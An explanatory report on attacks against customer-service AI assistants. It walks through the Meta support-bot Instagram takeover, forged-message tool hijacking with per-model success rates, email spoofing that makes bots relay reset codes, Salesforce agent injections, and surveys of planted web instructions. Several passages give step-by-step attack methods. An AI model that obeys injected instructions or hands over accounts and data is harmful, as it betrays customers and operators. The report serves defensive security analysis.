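The attack is hard to place in the usual classes of security flaw. Ahmeti's first report mentioned cross-site scripting in its title, but the second mentioned only data leakage and phishing, and none of his published examples ran code on ChatGPT's page. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. ChatGPT displayed a link, as it does in thousands of harmless answers.

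### What a safe display cannot remove

A chat window can block all code because answers to customers almost never need any. Blocking all links is harder, because the bottle shop wants its assistant to send customers to product pages and delivery information. The shop could allow only links to its own site and block images from other servers, which would stop Ahmeti's methods. A general assistant that summarises the web can't be restricted so tightly.

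A trusted address doesn't guarantee a safe page either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* reports that criminals used ChatGPT's code display to build a page on ChatGPT's own domain. The page claimed the service was down and told visitors to download the desktop app, which led them to malware. Push Security, which found the campaign, warned that most scanning tools trust such an address. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, describes a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" that posed as an official model and sent people to a fake security check. The criminals in these cases exploited the same trust in a familiar name that hijackers do, but without taking over anyone's conversation.

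An attacker can deceive customers with plain text, without links or images. A planted review might make the shop's assistant give customers a false phone number for refunds, or ask for their password to "confirm" an order. Software that strips out code wouldn't stop this, because the answer contains no code. Real shops give out phone numbers and ask customers to confirm their details, so the wording alone may not reveal the fraud.

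An attack that relies on persuasion is less likely to work than one that runs code, because the customer has to believe the message and act on it. Ahmeti advises people to treat everything an AI system writes as potentially untrustworthy. But customers usually open a shop's chat window for an answer they can rely on, and they have little reason to suspect a message that appears to come from the shop.

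## Tools and identity checks turned against customers

If an assistant can act on accounts, an attacker can harm a customer without the customer doing anything, for example by asking the assistant to change the email address on the customer's account. A false phone number in an assistant's answer does harm only if a customer believes it and calls.

### The confused deputy

Suppose the bottle shop connects its assistant to the order database so that customers can ask where their parcels are. The shop's order page shows customers only the orders that belong to their login. But the assistant's lookup tool can read every order, and the model fills in the order number from the conversation. A stranger who types another customer's order number will get that customer's delivery details unless some other part of the software checks whose order it is.

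The assistant is then a confused deputy, using its own authority to carry out an order from someone who has no right to give it. The term dates from the 1980s (Malwarebytes, *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers*, 2026), so the problem is much older than language models.

To prevent this, the shop has to know who is asking and whether that person owns the order. The model can't establish either from the conversation alone, because a thief who has found the order number on a discarded label can write the same message a customer would: "Where is my parcel? The order number is 4417."

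### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of Facebook or Instagram. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that Meta extended it to all accounts in March 2026, with the ability to reset passwords. At the launch, Meta said it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

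An assistant for locked-out users can't ask them to log in first, so it needs some other proof of identity. In late May, videos on Telegram and X showed how little proof Meta's assistant required. Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, and Krebs on Security (2026) give accounts of the videos that fit together as follows:

1. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home. This avoided Instagram's automatic alarms.
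2. He started an ordinary password reset for the target's account and chose to chat with the support assistant.
3. He gave the target's username and asked the assistant to link a new email address, which was his own.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address.
5. He typed the code into the chat, and the assistant showed him a button for resetting the password.
6. He chose a new password and took over the account.

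A one-time code normally helps to prove identity because the company sends it to an address it already has on file. In this case, the code went to the attacker's own email address, so it did not help to prove that he was the customer.

Some attackers may also have fooled an automated identity check. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* cites a claim by the security blog The CyberSec Guru that attackers used AI to turn victims' public photos into realistic selfie videos that passed the check. Meta's letters to the authorities do not mention this.

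The stolen accounts included those of the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Attackers also took the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and posted messages mocking President Trump. Other thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers claimed the names they had taken were worth more than $500,000.

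### How many accounts, and for how long

According to Meta's official figures in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people, began on April 17, and was discovered on May 31. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains how the company counted the 37 people affected in that state. Meta included anyone whose password had been reset through the tool, who did not use two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls 37 an upper bound because some of those people may have been owners recovering their own accounts. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, the true total is somewhat below 20,225.

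Internal Meta documents put the number of affected accounts higher, at about 34,000, according to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). Hackers got into 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. Two-factor authentication may have kept the hackers out of the other 14,000 after the password reset, but Isaac and Tan do not say so.

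How well two-factor authentication protected accounts is also unclear. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites researchers who said that even accounts with this protection were taken over. Meta says attackers could log in only to accounts whose owners had not turned it on. Meta has login records that the researchers lacked, but it also has an interest in reporting fewer stolen accounts. Engadget adds that Telegram users had been discussing the method since March, so the first thefts may have come before April 17.

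Meta shut down the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the reset links the tool had created, and made affected users prove their identity again. In its *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on June 12, Meta said it had fixed the bug and warned that intruders might also have entered linked Facebook and Threads accounts. According to the internal documents, Meta decided to pause only one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and keep the rest of its AI support running. By September, Meta was preparing to offer the same function in more countries, according to Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* ("Hackers got Meta's own AI to hand over Instagram accounts").

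### The owner may never have opened the chat

Victims did not need to have used Meta's assistant to lose their accounts. Jane Wong, a security researcher who lost hers, said that someone had changed her password without her knowledge after password reset attempts throughout the previous day. Victims also told 404 Media that they could not reach a human at Meta to get their accounts back.

Any assistant with authority over accounts can harm people who have never used it. Customers who distrust chatbots and ignore links in their answers are as exposed as anyone else. Only the attacker sees warnings in the chat window. The operator may also see nothing unusual, because the conversation looks like a polite user getting help with a lost account.

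Only something outside that conversation can protect the account's owner. Two-factor authentication protected some Instagram users, if Meta's description is right. A code sent to the email address already on file would have protected many more, because the attacker could not have read it.

### Prompt injection or a missing check?

The Indian Express and The Decoder both call the Instagram thefts prompt injection. Willison (2026) thinks the case hardly qualifies, and advises against giving a support bot the power to take over an account in a single step. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended," and that a bug in separate code had kept it from comparing the new email address with the one on the account.

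The published videos show the attacker asking the assistant to link an email address and send a code, both of which Meta had built it to do. They do not show a prompt injection, in which the attacker's text makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. A web form with the same missing check would have let the same thieves in. According to Meta's explanation, even a model that followed every role label perfectly would have sent the code.

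Meta's explanation in the letter is incomplete. Meta describes a reset link sent to the wrong address, but the videos show a code and then a button in the chat, so the letter may simplify what happened. Meta also doesn't say whether it had instructed the assistant to confirm ownership. If it had, and the assistant skipped that step because someone asked politely, part of the fault lies in the model. Meta also designed the whole system, including an assistant that let a stranger choose where it sent the code.

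Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this particular tactic, but he says that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this work. He is right about tactics that rely on persuading a model, because an attacker can always rephrase a request. But a program that sends reset codes only to an address already on file would block this attack however the attacker phrased it. One reader made a similar point in the comments under Schneier's post.

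Account recovery is harder for people who have lost access to their old email address as well as their password. A strict rule would lock them out for good. To help them, a company has to accept some other evidence, and if the assistant judges that evidence from the conversation, Schneier's objection applies in full. Still, Meta says its automated support raised the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year.

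### Turning a notification tool on the staff

In the Instagram case, the attackers apparently asked for a service the assistant already offered. In their tool hijacking experiment, Kaya and colleagues tried to make an assistant use a tool against the operator's instructions.

They gave their test bottle shop's assistant a tool for Slack, a messaging service that many companies use internally. Whenever a customer mentioned the brand or a purchase, the assistant was supposed to post a short notice of the topic in the "notifications" channel. The model filled in both the topic and the channel for each post, and only a written instruction limited it to that channel.

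The attacker claimed that the tool's instructions had changed, and tried to make the assistant post in the "general" channel, which everyone in the company can read, with a malicious web address in place of the topic. Employees would see a link posted by their own company's system. Like the Instagram users, they would not have taken part in the conversation that produced it.

The researchers used the same models, system prompts and ten-run trials as in their prompt extraction tests. They again sent the attack either as an ordinary user message or as a forged system or assistant message, though only the OpenAI models could receive a forged system message. The table shows the share of runs in which the assistant posted the attacker's link to the general channel.

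| Models and label | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models), forged system message | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI, forged assistant message | 4% | 34% | 36% |
| OpenAI, user message | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Anthropic (3 models), forged assistant message | 73% | 90% | 100% |
| Anthropic, user message | 33% | 40% | 33% |
| Google (3 models), forged assistant message | 97% | 100% | 100% |
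| Google, user message | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's text doesn't match its table on user messages. Kaya and colleagues write that the success rate is 20–100%, depending on the provider, but the lowest rates in the table are 0–2%, for OpenAI's models. The table gives OpenAI's average as 0.2 successes in ten runs, which is 2% but may have been misread as 20%. They also write that forged messages succeed much more often than user messages, which is true for OpenAI and Anthropic but not for Google, whose models obeyed the user message every time.

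Going by the table, a plug-in that stopped visitors from forging messages would have protected the OpenAI models almost completely and the Google models not at all. Anthropic's average combines very different results. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the user message in all 30 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 never followed the user message but followed the forged assistant message in all 30.

Hardening the system prompt had almost eliminated prompt extraction through user messages, but it did not help here. Across all 11 models, user messages succeeded in 37% of runs with the basic prompt and 38% with the hardened one. Hardening often made forged messages more effective. GPT-4.1 never followed the forged assistant message under the basic prompt, but followed it in all ten runs under each hardened prompt.

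Kaya and colleagues conclude that securing the system prompt and securing the tool's instructions are largely separate tasks. One possible reason is that the hardened prompt barred the assistant from acting outside its role, but sending notifications was part of that role. The attacker changed only where the notice went and what it contained. This doesn't explain why hardening raised some attack success rates, and the researchers offer no reason.

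The experiment used one attack and one tool, with models released by mid-2025. Among the live chatbots the researchers found with tools, only 10 used the Slack tool. They did not test the custom tools some operators had defined, because doing so could have changed something on a real website.

The most popular plug-in had another weakness, which was visible without touching the tools. During a chat, it sent the visitor's browser the raw result of each tool call before the model had processed it. If an order lookup returned a customer's full record, a technically minded visitor could read all of it, even if the assistant's answer gave only the delivery date.

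### Email addresses as proof of identity

Some assistants also answer email and have to identify the customer who wrote to them. They can get this wrong in many ways, and Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe several from De Ceukelaire's DEF CON talk.

Some assistants identified customers by the sender's address shown in the email. The sender's software fills in that field, so an attacker could enter a customer's address and write to the assistant as that customer. In some cases, the attacker could also receive a copy of the assistant's reply, with any private details it contained.

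Companies can guard against forged senders with email authentication, which checks that a message came from the domain listed as its source. But an email can contain more than one sender address, so authentication helps only if the address it checks is also the one used to open the account. De Ceukelaire found that the authentication software could approve an address the attacker owned while the assistant opened the account belonging to another address in the same message.

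Two programs can read the same email address differently. The rules for email addresses allow comments, which mail software ignores. In one case, an attacker put a customer's address in a comment inside his own working address. The mail software delivered his messages to him, so he passed the identity check. The software behind the assistant also read the comment and returned the customer's profile. Each program followed its own rules, so testing either one alone would probably not have revealed the problem.

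A similar mismatch weakened a limit on guessing. An assistant asked for an emailed code before it would change a phone number, and blocked the user after a few wrong attempts. When the attacker wrote the same email address in a slightly different form, the counter treated it as new and allowed three more guesses. The extra guesses help only if the system keeps the same code instead of issuing a new one each time.

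An attacker can sometimes avoid the assistant's checks by calling a phone line with weaker ones. Some automated phone lines recognise customers by the number they call from, which a caller can fake. Others ask for the last four digits of a Social Security number. There are only 10,000 possibilities, and in one case De Ceukelaire's side took over an account by trying them.

Email from a customer's own mail server may contain someone else's words. De Ceukelaire described how an automatic out-of-office reply could carry a stranger's instruction back to a company's assistant. The reply passed authentication because the customer's server had sent it, even though the customer hadn't written it.

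### Phishing from the company's own address

Many chat windows offer to email the visitor a transcript of the conversation. If the visitor can enter any address, an attacker can get the assistant to write a message that helps a scam, then have the transcript sent to a stranger. The email comes from the company's real support address, which spam filters and careful readers both have reason to trust.

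Ayoub and De Ceukelaire think most security teams would treat this by itself as a curiosity. It becomes more serious when combined with a forged sender address. One company's chatbot let customers continue a chat by email and didn't verify the sender's address. De Ceukelaire emailed it using a customer's address as the sender, and it sent that customer a phishing message from the support address.

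The planted bank transfer at Bunq also produced a false message in a trusted channel, but only after the customer asked the assistant a question. Fraud sent by transcript can reach someone who hasn't contacted the company in years or has never been its customer.

A support inbox can also expose the company itself, because it receives password reset codes for the company's accounts with other services, such as social media. De Ceukelaire sent an assistant an email telling it what to do with the next message from a certain service, then asked that service for a password reset. When the code arrived, the assistant passed it to him. The assistant needed only permission to read the inbox and open web addresses.

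### A whole customer database

A tool that reads many records can expose all of a company's customers at once. In August 2025, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated this on a copy of a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making such assistants. The original agent, which Microsoft had featured in a video, answered customers on its own using company documents and data.

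*A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how Zenity built a replica of McKinsey's customer service agent and connected it to a test version of Salesforce, a widely used system for storing customer records. The researchers got the replica to reveal its private documents and list its internal tools. It then gave them complete customer records without human approval. The records were not real, and nobody attacked McKinsey's own agent.

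Microsoft blocked the injection that Zenity had used and paid the researchers $8,000, according to Zenity's summary, *Pwn the Enterprise*. The demonstration shows how an agent could fail in mid-2025, but the same text should not work today. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said at the time that companies would have to manage this weakness because nobody could fix it. Zenity sells products for managing it, but his view is close to what David C later wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. After one injection is blocked, the agent still has the same access to the records, and another wording may get through.

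Mitchell reports that Zenity warned that more than 3,500 public agents remained open to similar attacks. In its own summary, Zenity says only that it found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. It does not say that it tested them all, so the figure is better read as a count of possible targets.

In the same series of talks, Zenity demonstrated an attack that changed customer records instead of stealing them. Many companies have a web form that turns a visitor's message into a case in Salesforce. The researchers put instructions in such a message. When a sales employee asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, Einstein read the message and replaced the email addresses of all the company's contacts with ones the attacker controlled. Only companies that had switched on a certain optional action were vulnerable. Salesforce told the researchers it was working on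 a fix but gave no date.

After such a change, the company's emails to its customers would go to the attacker's server first. The attacker could read each one and alter it before sending it on. The customers, who might never have used the company's assistant, would still receive their mail.

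## Control of the platform behind the assistant

When a customer asks the bottle shop's assistant about a refund, the question passes through several programs before it reaches the model, and the answer passes back through some of them. An outsider who controls one of these programs can read the question and send the customer a different answer, without having to plant a review or persuade the model of anything. The outsider may also find the keys that the assistant uses to access the shop's other systems.

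Taking control of the platform is harder than posting a comment, but an attacker who does it can reach every customer who uses the assistant, and sometimes other companies' customers too.

### Rogue Agent

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service that companies use to build chatbots and voice assistants, which Google calls agents. Developers lay out the conversation in a playbook, which can include Code Blocks. These are pieces of the developers' own Python code that check what a customer has typed or fetch data from another system. *Rogue Agent* (2026), from the security software company Varonis, describes how the company's researchers used a Code Block in one agent to take control of others.

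Google ran the Code Blocks on its own servers. A company groups its agents and other cloud resources into projects, and all the agents in a project that used Code Blocks shared one environment for running them. The company could neither see into this environment nor change its settings. One file there contained the program that ran every Code Block, and the researchers found that a Code Block could overwrite it. The attack worked like this:

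1. The attacker had permission to edit the playbooks of one agent.
2. He added a Code Block that downloaded an altered version of the file and put it in place of the original.
3. From then on, the altered program ran whenever any agent in the project used a Code Block.
4. The program could read the whole conversation, including earlier questions and answers, and it sent a copy to the attacker's server.
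5. It could also send the customer a message as the agent, using a function that Google provides for fixed replies. The message asked the customer to log in again, and the attacker collected whatever the customer typed next.

The attacker could then restore the original Code Block to hide what he had done, while the altered program kept running.

Suppose an agency builds assistants for the bottle shop and a pharmacy in one project. If both assistants used Code Blocks, a freelancer with permission to edit only the shop's assistant could have read what the pharmacy's customers asked about their medicines. The pharmacy could have checked its own assistant's playbook and found nothing wrong.

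The shared environment had two other weaknesses. It was outside the barrier that Google offers to keep data inside protected services, so it could connect freely to the internet even when a company had set up that barrier. It also gave the researchers a credential for one of Google's own accounts, but that account had few permissions.

### Who could have used it

This attack required an edit permission, so the only realistic attackers were a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account (The Hacker News, 2026). A dishonest employee would still be an outsider to the customers' conversations, because he would be acting for himself and not for the company.

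The flaw affected only agents that used Code Blocks. Varonis writes that attackers could control every agent in the same project, but an agent without Code Blocks never ran the altered program. Varonis doesn't estimate how many companies were exposed. It says 80% of the Fortune 500 use AI agents, but that figure covers agents of all kinds. The researchers tested the attack only in their own Google Cloud environment. Google's system starts and stops copies of a program as demand changes, and Varonis doesn't report how long the altered file would have survived on a busy service.

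Varonis reported the flaw to Google in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the problem in June. Varonis published its findings on July 7 and said it knew of no real attack that had used the flaw. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the same in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), and added that customers didn't need to do anything. Varonis, however, writes that it and Google both recommend checking past changes to playbooks. I would check them, because the fix doesn't rule out that someone read customers' conversations before June.

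Google had already fixed a similar problem in the same service. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes a flaw that the security firm reported in June 2025. Some Dialogflow tools ran under an account that Google had given broad permissions. Someone who could edit one agent's tools could point a tool at a different address and change how the tool proved its identity. When a user's question next triggered the tool, its request carried the account's authority and could start programs in the company's cloud that the attacker had no right to run. Google marked the flaw as fixed in October 2025. Tenable's advisory calls the flaw critical in the summary but rates the risk as low, so its seriousness is unclear.

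Both flaws gave people more power than their permissions seemed to allow. An operator might let a marketing employee edit a playbook to reword the assistant's greeting, without realising that the same permission lets the employee, or anyone who steals the employee's password, run code. Even after Google's repair, anyone with permission to add Code Blocks can still run code, because Code Blocks are designed to do that.

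### Why a better model would not have helped

In the Rogue Agent attack, the attacker's program wrote the false login request and sent it to the customer without involving the model. The attack would have worked just as well against a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly, because training can only change how a model responds to the text it receives.

A filter for prompt injections would have found nothing either, because the customer's question was innocent and no hostile instruction was on its way to the model. A filter on outgoing messages might detect that the assistant was asking for a password, but it would have to check the message after the attacker's program had written it and run somewhere the attacker couldn't alter the filter.

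An attacker can also compromise the software at an earlier stage, when it prepares the model's instructions. A more obedient model may make this kind of attack worse.

### An error page that gave away the password

In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the security consultancy SRLabs describe an assistant that a large organization had put on the public internet. They don't name the organization, which has since fixed the problems.

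The researchers began by reading the code that the assistant's web page sent to their browser. It contained the address of the server behind the assistant, which is common and often harmless. They sent that server a badly formed request, and it replied with a detailed error page.

The organization had left on a debug setting that programmers use while building a website. When something goes wrong, the setting displays the program's internal data to help them find the mistake. On this server, the data included the system prompt and the administrator's username and password. The researchers note that the password was also on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords.

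The researchers logged in to the administration panel, which didn't require two-factor authentication. There they could read every conversation, open users' uploaded files, and change the assistant's persona and behavior settings. They don't report changing the persona or settings, but an attacker could have done so to make the assistant act against everyone who used it.

An attacker with access to the administration panel can replace the operator's real instructions for every user, whereas someone who forges a system message in his own conversation affects only that conversation. The model receives the attacker's instructions through the usual software, labeled as the operator's, so a model trained to prioritize operator instructions will give them the same priority.

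The panel also displayed working login tokens, codes that prove to other services that a user has already logged in. The tokens came from Entra ID, the Microsoft service the organization used for its staff accounts. The researchers decoded one and found that it let them look up anyone's profile in the organization. They tried a single query, and it worked. The directory held millions of accounts belonging to current and former employees, most of whom may never have used the assistant.

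Rehme and colleagues blame the pressure to launch AI products quickly, which focuses attention on the model rather than the ordinary server behind it. They add that these assistants collect powerful credentials because they need access to documents, calendars and identities. One case can't show how common such mistakes are, and SRLabs sells the kind of review that finds them. But each step used a well-known fault in web software and required no skill with language models.

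### The theft from Salesloft Drift's customers

In August 2025, criminals used the credentials of the chatbot Drift in a much larger theft. Drift belongs to the sales software company Salesloft, and companies put it on their websites to talk to potential customers. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to their other systems to track their contact with customers.

Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the customer record system. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce then issues an OAuth token, a code that Drift presents with later requests instead of a password. Anyone who has a copy of the token can make the same requests from any computer until somebody cancels it.

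Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of Mandiant, the security firm the company hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other services. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* notes that Salesloft did not say how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

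*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the theft, describes how the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from August 8 to at least August 18. The data included user records, sales opportunities and support cases. The attacker then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Google's researchers think collecting these credentials was the attacker's main purpose. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens.

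At first, Salesloft believed that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, and Google repeated this in its August 26 report. Two days later, Google found that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email, which connects to a company's mailboxes. The attacker had used them on August 9 to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

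It is unclear how many companies lost data. Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, while The Record reported dozens of large ones. The higher figure may include companies whose data the attacker could have reached but did not take.

Cloudflare, one of the victims, had used Drift to let website visitors get in touch. According to Cloudflare, the attacker reached only its Salesforce cases, the records it creates when customers contact support or when its staff discuss customers' problems. Some customers had included secrets in their support messages. Techzine reports that Cloudflare found 104 of its customers' access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it had no evidence that anyone had misused them. A customer could lose a token this way without ever opening the Drift chat window.

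### The chatbot's answers did not change

The accounts from Google and Salesloft describe stolen tokens and exported data but don't mention false chat messages. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), a warning issued on September 12, calls Drift an AI chatbot but also describes only data theft through its tokens. No one has reported that visitors who used Drift that August got different answers than before.

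The attacker copied the tokens that gave Drift its authority and used them himself, so the theft was not a hijack of the assistant. In a confused deputy attack, he would have tricked Drift into using that authority for him. The chat product mattered because it was connected to so many companies' records and because one supplier kept the tokens for all of them.

The FBI's warning also covers a second group of criminals, which went after the same kind of Salesforce data. They called companies' support centres, pretended to be from the IT department and talked employees into giving them access. The attacker who used Drift's tokens did not have to deceive anyone at the companies whose data he took, so no employee there had a chance to refuse him.

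Companies that worry mainly about a chatbot saying the wrong thing can easily miss this risk. Testing Drift's answers would have shown nothing unusual. The US brokerage regulator FINRA instead told its member firms to limit what third-party applications can do.

### A provider's key in every visitor's browser

A plug-in that runs on the site's own server also holds a key. This API key is a secret code that the model provider uses to identify and bill the account sending a request. The key should stay on the server, but Kaya and colleagues found one plug-in, used on more than 130 sites in August 2024, that contacted the model provider directly from the visitor's browser. To do this, it had to send the operator's OpenAI key to the browser, where it arrived in plain text.

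Anyone who knew where to look could copy the key and send requests at the operator's expense. They could use the model without the shop's system prompt or rules, so they could have it write computer code without first getting around the assistant's restrictions. If they used up the operator's credit, the chatbot would stop answering customers.

Someone who steals the key can use up the owner's credit and, more seriously, might be able to read what a shop's customers have typed. Kaya and colleagues used their own key to view OpenAI's records of requests from their test plug-ins, and found messages from this plug-in there. They did not test this on anyone else's account, and the result would depend on what the key permitted and what the provider had stored.

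The plug-in's makers fixed only part of the problem, even after a second reminder. By April 2025, the number of sites using the plug-in had risen to about 200.

### When the supplier's code runs on the shop's page

Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5, 2025, to secure it, and brought it back on September 16. While it was offline, the chatbot was missing from customers' websites because the Drift snippet still on their pages loaded nothing. The snippet is a few lines of code that fetch the rest of the chat software from the supplier whenever someone opens the page.

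A supplier that can remove a chat window from all its customers' sites at once can also change it on all of them, and so can an intruder who gains control of the code the supplier sends out. The intruder could make the chat window ask for passwords or copy each conversation to his own server. A snippet in a page normally has the same access as the shop's own code, so he might also be able to record what customers type into the payment form. Many suppliers put the chat window in a separate frame, which the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page, but the snippet that creates the frame usually runs in the page itself. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports that the Drift attacker changed any of this code.

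An attacker who breaks into a chatbot supplier's systems can affect a great many shops without breaking into any of them. In April 2025, about 12,200 of the sites that Kaya and colleagues counted used plug-ins hosted by a supplier, and more than half of those relied on the same supplier. Because these suppliers assemble the model's context, an intruder could add an instruction as a genuine system message, and neither the shop nor the model could distinguish it from one the supplier had written.

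Running the plug-in on the shop's own server removes that supplier from the conversation, but the shop still relies on the supplier's code. The two most popular WordPress plug-ins in the study each had more than ten entries for ordinary web flaws in CVE, the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. These flaws included SQL injection and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in person's browser send a request they never intended. If that person is the shop's administrator and the request changes the assistant's settings, an outsider can rewrite the system prompt without learning the password. Kaya and colleagues don't say whether any of the listed flaws allowed this. A long list of entries can also mean that many people have examined a plug-in, but if so, they missed the history-forging flaw for nearly two years.

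Chatbot suppliers also rely on other companies to handle data. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three more such companies for its services, which include Drift. One was Ada, another chatbot company. A shop that uses Drift may now depend on the security of all three, although it signed a contract only with Salesloft.

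## What has been seen in real attacks and why it goes unnoticed

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far, usually on their own accounts and to get a flaw fixed. A shop deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know whether criminals use these attacks and whether the attacks have harmed customers. The evidence comes in four grades.

| Grade | What it establishes | Examples | What it leaves open |
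|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in a laboratory | The attack works on a set-up the researchers chose | Comments planted in a test bottle shop; the copy of McKinsey's customer service agent | Whether it works on a product in use |
| Found in a live product | A real company's assistant was open to the attack | Bunq's two-cent transfer; Lenovo's support chat | Whether anyone hostile used it |
| Planted in the wild | Someone outside research is trying to influence AI systems | Hidden instructions on web pages; "Summarize with AI" buttons | Whether any assistant obeyed |
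| Confirmed to have harmed someone | There are real victims | The Instagram thefts; the data stolen through Salesloft Drift | How many similar cases nobody has reported |

The grades measure the quality of the evidence, not the danger of the attack. A flaw in a live product means that an attack could succeed, even if only the researchers ever tried it. When an instruction is found on a public web page, somebody has tried an attack, but it's possible that no assistant ever read the instruction.

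Laboratory results often look the most alarming because researchers choose the target. In August 2026, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* described a test for the security company Forcepoint. The attack worked every time, but the summarizer had no protection against injections, so the result may not apply to products with such protection.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

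In 2026, four groups published searches for planted instructions on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the fullest figures in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier ones. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches by hand, grouping similar ones.

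Researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. The sites' operators had written 81% of them. More than half of these were in header fields, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. A plug-in's crawler that keeps only visible text would miss them.

Visitors had posted only 220 of the instructions, on 81 hosts, in places such as blog comments and forums. These are the most relevant to the bottle shop, because a hostile review would be the same kind of content. Another 2,124 were in material that outsiders write and a platform displays, such as job advertisements. A marketplace whose assistant reads sellers' listings would be exposed to those too.

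Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two search services that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387, to study what the instructions were for. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce rubbish, such as strings of random numbers, and about a quarter were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. Some 1,500 promoted a product, person or source. Only 13 were meant to steal data, nine of them by getting the system prompt. Judging by the wording, the researchers think these 13 were mainly aimed at customer service assistants.

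Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published the results in April. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, used Gemini to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to win recommendations, requests to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most seemed to come from individuals running experiments or playing jokes. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

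The other two reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March. Its examples come from the team's telemetry, the data it collects from real web traffic. The report covers 12 cases briefly and a scam page selling "military glasses" in more detail. The page contained 24 hidden instructions, in several languages and encodings, telling any AI system that reviewed advertisements to approve the page. Of all the instructions Unit 42 detected, 28.6% asked for irrelevant output, 14.2% for the destruction of data, and 9.5% for approval from an AI moderator. Unit 42 doesn't say how many instructions it detected in total.

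In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* listed ten instructions that Forcepoint had found by searching for four phrases. One told AI systems to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 lists the same page, so the two sets of cases overlap. Others hardly look like crimes. One asked for a poem about corn, and another asked for repeated mentions of cows. A third sat in the page's code under the label "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was a disguise, but the site's developers may have been joking.

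| Survey | Where it looked | What it counted | What it says about hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl edition, plus two scanning services | 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts | More than half meant to disrupt AI systems; 13 attempts to steal data |
| Google | Several Common Crawl editions | No total given | No share given; malicious category up 32% in three months |
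| Unit 42 | Its own telemetry | 12 short cases and the scam page described, no total given | 14.2% aimed to destroy data; 9.5% to get past AI moderation |
| Sewani | Forcepoint's telemetry | 10 instructions | No share given |

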